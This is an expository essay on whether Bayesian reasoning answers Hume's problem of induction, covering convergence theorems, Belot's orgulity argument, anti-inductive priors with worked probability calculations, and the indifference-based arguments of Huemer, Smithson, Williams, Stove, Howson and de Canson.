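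Francesca Zaffora Blando explains in *Pride and Probability* (2024) that there is no outside guarantee of this. The theorem concerns only what the reasoner believes, and it leaves them unable, from their own point of view, to doubt that they can learn from experience. She quotes Skyrms on why it makes no sense for them to ask whether they might be in the exceptional set of cases, which has probability zero. That probability is their own degree of belief, so they already believe they are not in it.

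A reasoner can expect its own prior to do best and still fail badly. Consider the hypothesis that every ball in an endless sequence is red. Someone whose prior matches the urn that gains the other colour gives this hypothesis probability zero, and no run of reds will raise it. If the balls are all red, this reasoner never finds out. That doesn't contradict Lévy's theorem, because the reasoner was certain from the start that the balls would not all be red. Laplace's reasoner also gives the hypothesis probability zero, but after a million reds would be almost certain that the next ball is red.

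Gordon Belot, in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), thinks that this certainty counts against the whole Bayesian account of rationality ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He considers questions that no finite amount of data can settle, such as whether a sequence of 0s and 1s is periodic (repeats some block for ever). A prior is open-minded about this question if, whatever has happened so far, some further data could push the probability of "periodic" above one half and other data could push it below. Belot shows that any reasoner with such a prior can be fooled by a sequence that repeats a block until the reasoner thinks it is probably periodic, then continues irregularly until the reasoner thinks it probably isn't, and keeps alternating in this way. The reasoner changes its mind for ever, although it was certain beforehand that it would not.

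Belot argues that these failures are typical, in a sense he takes from topology. Suppose two players take turns extending a sequence, each adding as many digits as they like. A set of sequences is *typical* if the second player can always force the result into it. For any open-minded prior, the second player can always produce a sequence on which it fails. Belot makes a similar point about daily snow forecasts, using a result of the statistician Philip Dawid. Bayesian forecasters are certain that, in the long run, their average forecast will match the frequency of snow, both on the days when they gave snow at least a 50% chance and on the other days. But in a place where it snows exactly when they give it less than a 50% chance, their forecasts are too low on every snowy day and too high on every other day.

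Belot acknowledges that no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can handle every sequence in problems like these. He objects that Bayesians must still be certain they will succeed, when a reasonable person might favor a method and still think there is some chance it will fail.

### Replies to Belot

One response is that topology is a bad guide to what anyone should believe. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, 2019) gives the example of a fair coin. Anyone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that the proportion of heads approaches 1/2. But the second player can prevent this by adding long blocks of heads and then longer blocks of tails, so the typical sequence has no such limit. If we had to give typical sets positive probability, nobody could believe that a coin is fair.

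Nielsen and Stewart think this example defeats only a version of the argument that Belot never made. Belot demands only that rationality permit people to give failure a positive probability, not that anyone do so. Nielsen and Stewart are sympathetic to the doubts about topology but prefer a different reply, from Adam Elga's *Bayesian humility* (2015). Lévy's theorem needs countable additivity, so someone whose prior is merely finitely additive can coherently be less than certain of reaching the truth.

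This kind of humility may have a serious drawback. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) examines priors on which a person's probabilities can approach certainty in a false hypothesis. It objects to calling people modest when they give that outcome a positive probability and will be unable to tell it from success.

Other replies keep countable additivity. Huttegger's earlier *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) argues that most of the worry disappears if we read the theorem as a claim about very long but finite runs of observations. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to probability theory. A reasoner can then give failure a real positive probability, but only for hypotheses that finite evidence cannot approximate. Zaffora Blando shows that the problem doesn't arise for quantities that finite data pin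 down ever more closely, such as a temperature revealed one binary digit at a time. For these quantities, if the prior gives every finite stretch of data a positive probability, convergence happens on every sequence, even one chosen by a saboteur.

Belot seems right that a theorem about what Bayesians believe is no evidence that their beliefs are accurate. But for someone choosing between an inductive and an anti-inductive prior, the dispute matters less than it appears to. Nielsen and Stewart prove that for every ordinary prior, there is a finitely additive prior that is modest in Belot's sense and gives the same probability to every finite sequence of data. The two priors therefore always make the same forecasts, and differ only in the probabilities they give to claims about the whole infinite sequence.

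### Which coherent priors permit scepticism?

Luciano Pomatto and Alvaro Sandroni, in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference* (2017), work out how much a coherent reasoner can doubt induction. Their reasoner, Bob, watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. He regards some sequences as laws of nature, such as all those a computer program could generate. He gives positive probability to each law and to there being no law.

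If Bob is a "Humean" sceptic, he keeps doubting that the data follow any law, no matter how long they have followed one. A "Goodman" sceptic remains unsure *which* law the data follow, even assuming there is one. Pomatto and Sandroni prove that a prior can permit either kind of scepticism without the other, and that it excludes both exactly when it is countably additive over events built from finite stretches of data and individual laws.

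A simplified version of their example shows how a Goodman sceptic thinks. Suppose Bob gives probability 1/2 to "red for ever" and 1/2 to "red up to some draw, then white for ever", but gives probability zero to the switch coming at any particular draw. After a thousand reds, he has ruled out only switching times that already had probability zero, so he still thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the reds will end. His prior violates countable additivity, which would require the probabilities of the individual switching times to add up to 1/2. The times remaining after a long run of reds would then have less and less total probability.

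Bob always assigns probability 1/2 to an eventual break, but he is certain that the next ball is red because a switch at that particular draw has probability zero. Pomatto and Sandroni prove a general result of this kind, the Pragmatic Induction Theorem. Enough data that follow a law will make Bob almost certain that the next thousand observations will follow it too, whether or not his prior is countably additive.

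The main idea of the proof is short. Suppose Bob gives "red for ever" a probability of 1%. The probability that the first n balls are all red goes down as n grows, but it can never go below 1%, so it has to level off. The probability of a thousand more reds, given n reds, is

P(first n + 1,000 balls red) / P(first n balls red)

and once the probabilities have levelled off, this is close to 1.

Pomatto and Sandroni conclude that some confidence in induction follows from coherence, but their result also depends on Bob giving each law a positive probability, which the axioms don't require. The prior that matches the urn gaining the other colour gives each individual infinite sequence probability zero, so the theorem does not apply to it. But a reasoner who gives a pattern a positive probability of lasting forever cannot coherently keep betting against it for as long as it lasts.

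## How evidence of order wears down an anti-inductive prior

An anti-inductive reasoner who thinks there is even a minute chance that induction works will start to reason inductively if the world stays orderly for long enough. Yudkowsky (2013), in *You only need faith in two things*, concludes that we have to take very little on trust. As far as the empirical world goes, we only need to give "induction works" a prior probability that is not "super-exponentially tiny", and orderly observations will do the rest. (The other article of faith is that a single large ordinal, a kind of infinite number that logicians use to measure the strength of mathematical systems, is well-ordered, and Yudkowsky relies on this for mathematics.)

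He reasons that anti-induction assigns orderly sequences a far lower probability than induction does, so by Bayes' rule, observing one makes anti-induction less probable. The post has no calculations, but a simple one makes "super-exponentially tiny" exact.

### Seventy red balls

Take the inverted version of Laplace's rule, which matches the urn that gains a ball of the other colour after each draw and gives another red a probability of 1/(k + 2) after k reds in a row. The probability that the first n balls are all red is therefore

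1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × … × 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)!

where the exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers up to that one. On Laplace's rule, the same run has probability

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Dividing the second result by the first gives n!, so a run of n reds multiplies the odds in favour of Laplace's rule by n!. Against a reasoner who is sure that each colour has a chance of 1/2, the same run multiplies the odds by 2ⁿ/(n + 1).

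| Reds in a row | Probability on Laplace's rule | Probability on the fair-coin prior | Probability on the inverted rule | Gain for Laplace over the coin | Gain for Laplace over the inverted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 1/720 | 5.3 | 120 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/1,024 | 1/39,916,800 | 93 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 1/21 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 70 | 1/71 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 8.5 × 10¹⁰¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

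Suppose someone starts out almost entirely anti-inductive, with odds of 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ for Laplace's rule against the inverted one. A run of n red balls multiplies those odds by n!. Since 69! is about 1.7 × 10⁹⁸ and 70! is about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁰, Laplace's rule becomes the more probable at the seventieth red ball. This person's probability that the next ball is red therefore rises abruptly, from 1.6% after 60 reds and 3% after 69 to 54% after 70 and 97.5% after 71.

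Someone who starts with the same odds against Laplace's rule but puts the rest of their belief on a fair coin takes much longer to change their mind. The likelihood ratio in favor of Laplace's rule passes 10¹⁰⁰ only at the 341st ball (2³⁴⁰/341 is about 6.6 × 10⁹⁹, and 2³⁴¹/342 is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰⁰). The inverted rule loses sooner because its wrong forecasts were more confident.

How small a prior must be to count as "super-exponentially tiny" therefore depends on the amount of evidence. After n reds, the inverted rule is still more probable than Laplace's rule only if the starting odds for Laplace's rule were below 1/n!. This threshold shrinks faster than any exponential because the nth ball divides it by n, which keeps growing. After a million reds, it is about 1 in 10^5,565,709. With a fair coin in place of the inverted rule, the threshold is about 1 in 10^301,024, and each further ball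 only about halves it.

Anti-induction can beat Laplace's rule on an ordered sequence. When red and white strictly alternate, the inverted rule gives the first hundred draws 51 times the probability that Laplace's rule does. Yudkowsky's claim that anti-induction does far worse "on any ordered sequence" therefore needs a broader inductive hypothesis that can also learn alternation. In the comments under the post, Qiaochu uses a Solomonoff prior for this, a mixture that includes every sequence a computer program could generate. If a reasoner gives "red and white alternate forever, starting with red" a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the inverted rule the rest, alternation becomes more probable than the inverted rule after 336 alternating draws.

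### How often can someone expect a break?

The inverted rule is one way to be anti-inductive, but any reasoner who keeps expecting an unbroken pattern to break faces a similar limit.

Let rₙ be the prior probability that the first n balls are all red, and let bₙ be the chance the reasoner gives to a break after seeing n reds. Each further red multiplies the probability of the run by one minus the chance of a break, so

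rₙ = (1 − b₀)(1 − b₁) … (1 − bₙ₋₁)

Now suppose the reasoner gives "red forever" some positive probability ε. As in the proof of the Pragmatic Induction Theorem, rₙ can then never fall below ε. But rₙ at least halves every time the reasoner gives a break a probability of one half or more and the ball comes out red, so this can happen at most log₂(1/ε) times. That is six times if ε is 1%, and 332 times if ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With ε at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the reasoner can give a break a probability of 10% or more at most 2,185 times, however long the reds continue. The same argument works for any smaller positive probability of a break, so bₙ has to approach zero.

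If the reasoner gives probability ε to Laplace's rule and zero to endless red, rₙ can't fall below ε/(n + 1). The limit grows with n, but extremely slowly. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a reasoner who sees a million reds in a row can have given a break a probability of at least 1/2 on no more than 352 of those draws.

A reasoner who always expects a break with probability at least one half must give a run of n reds a probability rₙ of 2⁻ⁿ or less. If the reasoner becomes ever surer of a break, with bₙ approaching 1, then rₙ must shrink faster than any exponential, as it does under the inverted rule. In both cases rₙ goes to zero, so a reasoner can stay anti-inductive about a pattern indefinitely only by giving probability zero to the pattern continuing forever.

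Giving endless order a probability of zero doesn't by itself make someone anti-inductive, since Laplace's rule also gives it zero. It doesn't seem fanatical to the person doing it, either. Yudkowsky requires only that someone not be "perfectly" confident that induction won't work. The inverted rule gives every finite run of reds a positive probability, so a person who follows it is never certain that the next ball will be white, or that the next million won't all be red. They are perfectly confident only that the reds won't continue forever and that Laplace's rule has no chance of being right.

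### A small prior is not a small commitment

The result that bₙ must approach zero is a limit theorem about universal laws, long known to philosophers. Norton (2010), in *Deductively Definable Logics of Induction*, shows that it depends less on probability theory than it seems to. The observations entailed by a law can narrow down the possibilities only so far, since they can never exclude the law itself. A similar theorem holds in many systems of inductive logic whose degrees of support are not probabilities, so the anti-inductive reasoner could not avoid the result by replacing probability with one of these systems.

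Yudkowsky treats the tiny prior as something almost anyone would grant. Norton thinks it is a much bigger concession than it looks, and strengthens the theorem to show this. He groups the balls into batches, with the first ball in one batch, balls 2 to 10 in the next, then balls 11 to 100, and so on. "Red forever" entails that every ball in every batch is red, so the theorem applies to whole batches. Once n is large enough, a reasoner whose first 10ⁿ balls were all red will be nearly certain that the next 9 × 10ⁿ will all be red. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found even the single-ball version so close to "jumping to conclusions" that he preferred to give universal laws no probability at all.

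Karl Popper also argued that a law's prior probability is zero. He held that before any evidence, we should treat the instances of a law as equally probable and independent of each other. If each has probability p below 1, then n of them together have probability pⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Norton answers that being instances of one law is a reason to think they are not independent. This seems right, but an anti-inductive or neutral reasoner doesn't have to accept it, because they doubt that there is any such law.

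Norton concludes that no prior probability for the law is neutral. A reasoner who gives the law a probability of zero will never learn it, whatever happens, while one who gives it any positive probability, however small, will become almost sure of its predictions after some finite amount of favourable evidence.

There are uncountably many infinite sequences of red and white, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Every reasoner therefore has to choose in advance which kinds of order they could ever become confident will last. What counts as evidence of order also depends on vocabulary, since a run of green emeralds before time T is equally a run of grue ones.

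### "Red until tomorrow"

Suppose one hypothesis is "red forever" and another is "red for 1,000 draws, then white". Both entail that the first 1,000 balls are red, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same amount after each of those draws. The ratio between them does not change until ball 1,001.

In Norton's example, nineteenth-century physicists tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found nothing. One hypothesis is that there is no ether. Another is that there is an ether, and the earth happened to be at rest in it during each experiment. Both entail the null results, so the results raise the probability of both by the same factor, although the second hardly seems to deserve the support. A Bayesian can give the second hypothesis a low prior. Norton objects that this takes "a curious prescience", because the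 prior has to be low by exactly the amount needed to cancel the support from results that nobody has seen yet.

A commenter under *You only need faith in two things* used this problem to argue that Yudkowsky's claim is false. Suppose someone assigns 99% probability to "the sun rises every day until day X" and 1% to induction. No sunrise before day X will shift probability from the first hypothesis to the second.

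Orderly observations can even strengthen the belief that the order is about to end. Suppose the person gives 99% probability to "red for 1,000 draws, then white" and 1% to Laplace's rule. The first hypothesis gives 1,000 reds in a row a probability of 1, whereas Laplace's rule gives that run a probability of only 1/1,001. After 1,000 red balls, the odds favoring the first hypothesis have therefore risen from 99:1 to about 99,000:1.

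The reply in the discussion was that such a person reasons inductively on almost every draw and makes only one bad forecast. If ball 1,001 is red, the hypothesis of a break is ruled out, and the person's forecasts then follow Laplace's rule. To be wrong again, the person must have given a separate share of the prior to a break at a later draw. Someone who expects a break at every draw loses at least half of the remaining probability each time, which again gives the limit of 2⁻ⁿ.

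The commenter is right that a small initial probability for induction need not grow quickly, or at all, while a rival hypothesis makes the same predictions. The reply is also right that the total number of serious mistakes is limited, but this limit doesn't determine when they happen. Someone who gives "red forever" a probability of 1% can make their six mistakes on the first six balls or after a billion of them. Norton points out that, for any large body of evidence, someone can choose a prior that makes a given hypothesis nearly certain in light of that evidence, or one that makes it nearly impossible.

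A limit on the number of mistakes may also be little comfort if one of them is bad enough. Another commenter imagined someone who is 99% sure that God will send everybody who has ever lived to hell on 1 January 2050 unless this person joins a monastery and cuts off all contact with the outside world. They join, and nothing they observe before 2050 gives them a reason to leave. They make only one forecasting error in their lifetime, but because of it they lose the life they would otherwise have had. Someone replied, accepting that people who care about their welfare as well as their accuracy must also avoid specifically harmful mistakes. This is a substantial concession, since it means that someone's beliefs can be unsafe to act on even if their prior for induction isn't super-exponentially tiny.

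### Has the argument assumed induction?

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how evidence could support the claim that induction works except through inductive reasoning, which would make the argument circular in the way Hume described.

According to the discussion, the promotion is deductive. Bayes' rule follows from the axioms of probability and the definition of conditional probability, so nobody has to argue that induction will keep working because it has worked before. The hypothesis already includes the prediction about the future. Laplace's rule gives another red a probability of 71/72 after 70 reds, whether or not anyone believes it. The Bayesian calculation only determines how much weight a person with a given prior should put on that forecast, and an anti-inductive reasoner can check that 70! is greater than 10¹⁰⁰ as easily as anyone else.

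The calculation in this reply is correct, and it shows that someone who already gives induction a small probability can't coherently ignore the evidence for it. But a sceptic will say that the small probability itself needs justification. If a reasoner gives Laplace's rule and all similar hypotheses zero probability, the same calculation leaves them at zero, because n! times zero is zero.

Howson, who treated the prior as a premise, would not have been troubled by this. Frank Ramsey had already objected that conditionalisation leads to justified beliefs only if the initial beliefs are justified too. Howson answered by justifying the rule for changing beliefs separately, without justifying the initial beliefs. De Canson argues in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* that this separation fails. Conditionalisation requires people to keep as much of their old opinions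 as the new evidence allows, and it is hard to see why they should do that if those opinions are mere prejudices.

De Canson's objection applies to the anti-inductive reasoner who switches to Laplace's rule at the seventieth ball. The switch is right by the standard of a prior that arbitrarily set the odds of induction at 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. In Yudkowsky's defence, the conclusion barely depends on that number. At odds of 1 to 10⁵⁰, the reasoner would have switched after 42 balls. So the exact starting probability needs no defence, but the arithmetic doesn't justify giving induction a probability above zero, or not giving nearly all the probability to a break in the pattern at ball 1,001, and both of those choices do need one.

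### The hidden white raven

Unlike "red until tomorrow", which will be tested tomorrow, some rivals of an inductive conclusion can never be tested. In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2022) considers the inference from "all the ravens we have seen are black" to "all ravens are black". The conclusion covers every raven, including those nobody will ever observe. If a demon always kept a white raven behind the observer's back, the observer would see exactly what they would see if every raven were black.

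Suppose someone gives 10% to "all ravens are black", 20% to "there is a white raven that I will never see", and 70% to various hypotheses on which they eventually see a white raven. As they see more black ravens and no white ones, the 70% shrinks towards zero, and the probability that the next observed raven is black goes to 1, as the limit theorem requires. But the first two hypotheses keep their ratio of one to two, so the probability that all ravens are black rises towards 1/3 and never exceeds it. The person ends up predicting their own observations inductively but remains anti-inductive about the ravens they will never see, giving nearly 2/3 probability to there being a white one among them.

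Here Lin calls a prior inductive if the hypothesis that all ravens are black starts out much more probable than the hypothesis that there is a hidden white raven, counterinductive if it starts out much less probable, and sceptical if the two are close. Someone who wants to conclude that all ravens are black has to treat a hidden white raven as less probable from the start. Subjective Bayesians allow this, but they also allow the opposite. Objective Bayesians, who want priors to be as even-handed as possible, seem to end up with the sceptical prior.

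Lin's own argument for the inductive prior is based on which methods can find the truth. No method can find it in every possible world, because a world with only black ravens and a world with a hidden white one produce identical observations. The next best thing is to find it *almost* everywhere, meaning in all but a negligible set of worlds. Roughly, a set is negligible if, whatever someone has observed so far, further observations could rule out the whole set.

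A method that infers "all ravens are black" after seeing only black ravens fails in the worlds where a non-black raven exists but is never observed. These are a negligible subset of the worlds that contain a non-black raven, because one could be observed at any point. A method that keeps inferring "not all ravens are black" from black ravens fails in every world where all ravens are black, so its failures are not negligible among those worlds.

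This concerns only the long run, so a method could start out anti-inductive and become inductive later. Lin rules that out by also requiring stability, which means that a method never abandons the truth once it reaches it. Suppose a method answers "not all black" after ten black ravens. In a world with a hidden white raven, that answer is true, so a stable method must keep giving it for as long as only black ravens appear. The observations are the same in worlds where all ravens are black, so the method would also keep giving the answer there, where it is false. A stable method that finds the truth almost everywhere can therefore never give the anti-inductive answer, even briefly. Lin proves a corresponding result for priors.

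Lin's argument is weakest in the step from "negligible" to "safe to disregard". "Negligible" is a topological notion here, like "typical" in Belot's work, and not a probabilistic one. So someone who gives the hidden raven twice the probability of its rival can accept all of Lin's theorems and reply that they probably live in one of the negligible worlds. Lin doesn't claim to answer every possible sceptic, and the argument starts from the explicit value premise that methods are better if they find the truth more widely and more stably.

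## Arguments that some priors are right before any evidence

Lin defends inductive priors by asking which methods find the truth in the long run. An older approach, Laplace's principle of indifference, derives a prior from ignorance alone. We have seen that the resulting prior depends on which cases someone treats as equally likely. Even with only three observations, it can be inductive, neutral or anti-inductive.

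### Three ravens

Suppose someone is about to see three ravens, each of which will be black (B) or white (W), and knows nothing else about their colours. If each of the eight possible sequences has probability 1/8, then BBB and BBW are equally probable, so after two black ravens the third is black with probability 1/2.

The observer could instead spread their belief equally over the four possible numbers of black ravens, from zero to three. BBB then gets probability 1/4, while BBW, BWB and WBB split 1/4 equally and get 1/12 each. After two black ravens, the third is black with probability 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4.

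We can get an anti-inductive answer by adapting Schwarz's invented colours. Call a raven *blight* if it is one of the first two and black, or if it is the third and white. Suppose an observer is indifferent between the four possible numbers of blight ravens. After seeing two black ravens, which are both blight, they will give probability 3/4 to the third being blight, and so only 1/4 to its being black.

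| Sequence | Equal weight to sequences | Equal weight to numbers of black ravens | Equal weight to numbers of blight ravens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| BBW | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| WWB | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| WWW | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Each of the other four | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Third raven black, after two black | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The last column may seem contrived, and Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* gives a similar case that almost everyone would call contrived. If you know only that someone has a playing card in their pocket, the probability that it is the four of clubs is 1/52. You could get 1/6 by giving equal probability to "a three", "a four" and "something else", and then splitting the fours equally between clubs and other suits, but nobody would take that answer seriously. Huemer admits that intuition is much less help in choosing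 between sequences and proportions, because it seems natural to assign equal probabilities to either. A sceptic about induction can therefore appeal to indifference as easily as Laplace can.

### Huemer's argument from explanation

Huemer tries to break the tie by asking which possibilities explain which. With one assumption made explicit, the argument has four premises:

1. Alternatives are equally probable for someone who has no reason to favour any of them.
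2. When there are several ways to divide up the possibilities, this principle applies to the division that is most basic in the order of explanation.
3. Each observation has an objective chance of coming out black, and this chance is the same every time.
4. Chances are more basic than outcomes, because they help to explain them.

By the principle of indifference, someone who knows nothing about the ravens should consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely to be the chance that a raven is black. This is Laplace's prior. Under it, after 98 black ravens in a row, the next one has a 99% probability of being black.

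Huemer thinks the first premise is close to true by definition. If you have no more reason to believe one alternative than another, you have equal reason to believe each, and probability here just measures how much reason you have.

Examples support the second premise. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue and green marbles, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. It seems much better to give each colour probability 1/3, so that the lamp is on with probability 1/3, because the draw explains the state of the lamp and not the other way round. Giving "on" and "off" probability 1/2 each would make red twice as probable as blue.

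The same idea resolves a standard puzzle about indifference. Sue drove 100 miles, which took her between one and two hours. If we are indifferent about how long the drive took, the probability that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If we are indifferent about her average speed, which was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, that probability is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3, because Sue's speed explains how long she took to cover a fixed distance.

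The fourth premise depends on what laws of nature are. If laws govern events, they can explain those events. But Hume thought that causation is nothing more than one kind of event regularly following another, and David Lewis held a similar view of laws, on which they summarise what happens. On such views, individual events are more basic than laws, so indifference applies to sequences of events, which gives the neutral prior.

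Huemer accepts this and counts it against such views, since they lead to the wrong probabilities. This inference is reasonable for people who already want an inductive prior. Someone still undecided about induction would need another reason to believe in laws that govern.

### Smithson's reply

The most serious objection is to the third premise, that the chance stays the same. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, points out that a sceptic already accepts past regularities and wants to know why they should continue. A constant chance guarantees that they will, at least roughly.

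Smithson reports an answer from the published version of Huemer's paper. Huemer gives the hypothesis of a constant chance some small probability and assumes the worst about the alternative, that past observations are irrelevant to future ones. A long run of black ravens is very improbable on the alternative, so the constant-chance hypothesis soon becomes the more probable one. If its probability starts at 1%, the probability that the next raven is black is 70% after ten black ravens and 95% after twenty.

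Smithson replies that no sensible sceptic would choose an alternative that makes the past so improbable. A better choice is the hypothesis that the chance was constant until now and is zero from now on. This fits the observations exactly as well as a chance that stays constant for ever, so the black ravens seen so far, however many, favour neither hypothesis over the other. If each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%, the probability that the next raven is black is 48% after twenty black ravens, and it approaches 1/2 for longer runs.

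The sceptic's "until now" refers to a different hypothesis as more ravens are observed. After twenty ravens, the hypothesis is that the chance changes after the twentieth, and after thirty it is that the chance changes after the thirtieth. Each hypothesis needs its own share of the prior, and at 1% each there is room for at most 99 of them beside the constant chance. One person with a fixed prior therefore can't keep making Smithson's sceptical forecast for ever, for the same reason that the person who expected "red until tomorrow" could not. But indifference was supposed to exclude a prior that expects a change after the twentieth raven, and it hasn't.

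Smithson's other argument doesn't have this limitation. We should not be indifferent between "the three of clubs" and "some other card", because there are 51 ways for the card to be something else. Smithson argues that we should not be indifferent between "constant" and "not constant" either, because there are many more ways for a chance to vary than to stay the same. He proposes treating alike all the ways a chance could behave over time. The chance is then as likely to be above 1/2 next time as below, whatever it has been so far, so past ravens give us no evidence about the next one.

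This is the equal weighting of sequences again, but with sequences of chances instead of colours. Huemer moved from outcomes to chances to escape the neutral prior, but the same choice arises for chances. We could avoid it by considering only chances that change gradually, so that tomorrow's is close to today's. That would make the forecasts inductive, but gradual change is a kind of uniformity, and Hume asked what entitles us to assume uniformity.

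The argument therefore seems to depend mostly on the third premise. Anyone who accepts that premise hardly needs the rest, because almost any prior over a constant chance is inductive, as the bag of coins example showed.

### How many kinds of law are there?

Indifference has a similar problem with simple laws. Laplace's prior gives zero probability to a law that all ravens must be black, but Huemer thinks that seeing enough black ravens in varied conditions should convince a scientist that there is such a law.

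Huemer's draft repairs this by applying indifference first to kinds of law. Deterministic laws get half the probability, split equally between "always black" and "never black", and probabilistic laws get the other half. The law that every raven is black then starts with probability 1/4, and observing 97 black ravens raises it to 98%. This gives a simple law the extra prior probability that Broad found it needs for modest evidence to make it probable.

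After a single black raven, the probability that the next one is black is now 83%, which Huemer calls scarcely believable. One suggested correction is to add a third possibility, that no law applies and black has a chance of 1/2. Giving each possibility a probability of 1/3 lowers the figure to 72%. It is hard to see any reason for using three possibilities other than that the result is easier to accept.

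Smithson objects to this too. The published paper divides laws into deterministic laws, probabilistic laws, and laws of the sort Hume believed in, and gives each a probability of 1/3. But we could equally well start with "Hume was right about laws" and "Hume was wrong", and give each 1/2. Giving equal probability to each of the most specific possibilities doesn't help, because there are so many more probabilistic laws that they would get all of the probability, and Smithson remarks that this can't be the way to settle a dispute about what laws are.

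### The argument from samples

Another approach tries to avoid using a prior over chances or kinds of law. Donald Williams proposed it in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove defended it in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). They start from the arithmetical fact that most large samples resemble the populations they come from.

Suppose there are a million ravens, in any mixture of black and white. In at least about 99.7% of all possible samples of 2,500, the proportion of black ravens is within three percentage points of the proportion in the population. Suppose we have one of these samples. Since nearly all samples match the population this closely, ours very probably does. We then find that all 2,500 ravens in it are black, so very probably at least 97% of the million are black.

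This argument is attractive because its arithmetic holds for every possible population, so it does not depend on nature being uniform. The step from "nearly all samples match" to "this one probably matches" also looks harmless, because it resembles the step from "nearly all the balls in this urn are red" to "the ball I am about to draw is probably red".

The argument runs into trouble at its last step, once we have seen the sample. Ian Hacking, in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), distinguished how good a statistical procedure looks before a trial from how well supported its result is afterwards. We can be 99.7% sure before drawing the sample that it will match the population, but once we have drawn it we need the probability that it matches *given that all 2,500 ravens in it are black*, which can be very different.

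Suppose someone is certain that exactly half of the million ravens are black. They accept the arithmetic, and before the draw they are 99.7% sure that the sample will match the population. When all 2,500 ravens turn out to be black, they conclude that the sample is very unrepresentative and expect slightly less than half of the remaining ravens to be black. This is the ten-ball urn on a larger scale. Someone who treats each raven's colour as a fair coin toss would also consider the sample very unrepresentative, but would expect exactly half of the rest to be black. Both can consistently accept that 99.7% of samples match the population while believing that this one doesn't.

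A defender of Williams and Stove could answer that these two people have strong opinions about the population, whereas the argument is meant for people who have none. But even for people without such opinions, the prior determines how much seeing only black ravens should affect their confidence that the sample is typical. The conclusion does follow on Laplace's prior, but the argument was supposed to work without our having to choose that prior over the others.

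The earlier step also has a weakness, because it treats every sample as equally likely to be ours. Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, says that we can reason probabilistically from samples to a population only if the samples were taken at random. A pollster can sample voters this way, but nobody can randomly sample all ravens, past and future, because next year's ravens have no chance of being in this year's sample. The same problem arises with grue emeralds. A random sample of all the emeralds that people will ever find would include some from after time T and would quickly show whether emeralds are green or grue, but all the samples we have come from before T.

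### Induction given a prior

Even if no argument singles out a prior, we cannot wait for evidence before having any probabilities. Huemer explains that if prior probabilities have no values, neither does the probability of any prediction given the evidence, however much evidence we collect. Anyone who thinks it arbitrary to prefer Laplace's rule at the start should find it just as arbitrary to adopt the rule after the first thousand observations.

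Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, agrees that we need a prior, but treats it as a premise that nothing could justify absolutely. Howson credits Hume with discovering that every sound inductive inference needs, besides the data, an assumption that favours some of the possibilities consistent with the data. For example, observing green emeralds supports "all emeralds are green" only if the prior doesn't favour "all emeralds are grue". In Howson's words, "you must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out" (a synthetic judgement says something about the world and is not true by logic alone).

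Howson adds that the exact shape of the prior matters less as the sample grows. Two people who assume a constant chance, and rule out no value near the observed frequency, will end up with similar estimates. That explains why scientists who start with different opinions often come to agree. The result doesn't apply to someone who rejects the constant chance, such as the person who expects a white raven after a hundred black ones.

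De Canson objects to this view that conditionalisation requires people to keep as much as they can of opinions that may be mere prejudices. The argument depends on an ambiguity in the rule. It could mean that people ought not to combine a given prior with any posterior (their probabilities after the evidence) except the one that conditionalising gives. Someone who has seen a hundred black ravens, and whose prior now leads them to expect a white one, could then obey the rule by deciding that the prior was silly. Or the rule could mean that anyone who has this prior *ought* to adopt that posterior.

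Howson needs the stronger reading, because a rule of inference has to specify what to conclude from the premises. But some of the most popular arguments for conditionalisation support only the weaker one. They include the argument that anyone who plans to update in some other way will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. De Canson names Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's argument as the most prominent one for the stronger reading. It establishes that conditionalising leads to the most accurate beliefs by the prior's own estimate. If we have no reason to trust the prior, we have no reason to trust that estimate. Conditionalising on an anti-inductive prior is also most accurate by that prior's own estimate, just as every immodest method is best by its own estimate.

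De Canson concludes that Howson's followers must either defend their priors, which Howson thought impossible, or stop treating conditionalisation as the logic of induction. Ramsey did the latter and recommended habits of thought that mostly produce true beliefs. De Canson's criticism seems right, but it undermines only Howson's claim to have solved Hume's problem, not the claim that evidence by itself never favours one prediction over another.

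### Irrational only from our perspective

Schwarz thinks that accepting this claim amounts to giving up. Our evidence strongly supports the views that greenhouse gases affect the climate and that the sun will rise tomorrow, though it doesn't prove them. Someone who has the same evidence but confidently denies them is being irrational, even if their probabilities are coherent. Solving the problem of induction would mean explaining why that person is irrational.

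Schwarz suspects Skyrms would say that such a person is irrational only from our perspective, and that no objective standard determines who is right. Schwarz therefore regards the subjectivist answer as a form of scepticism.

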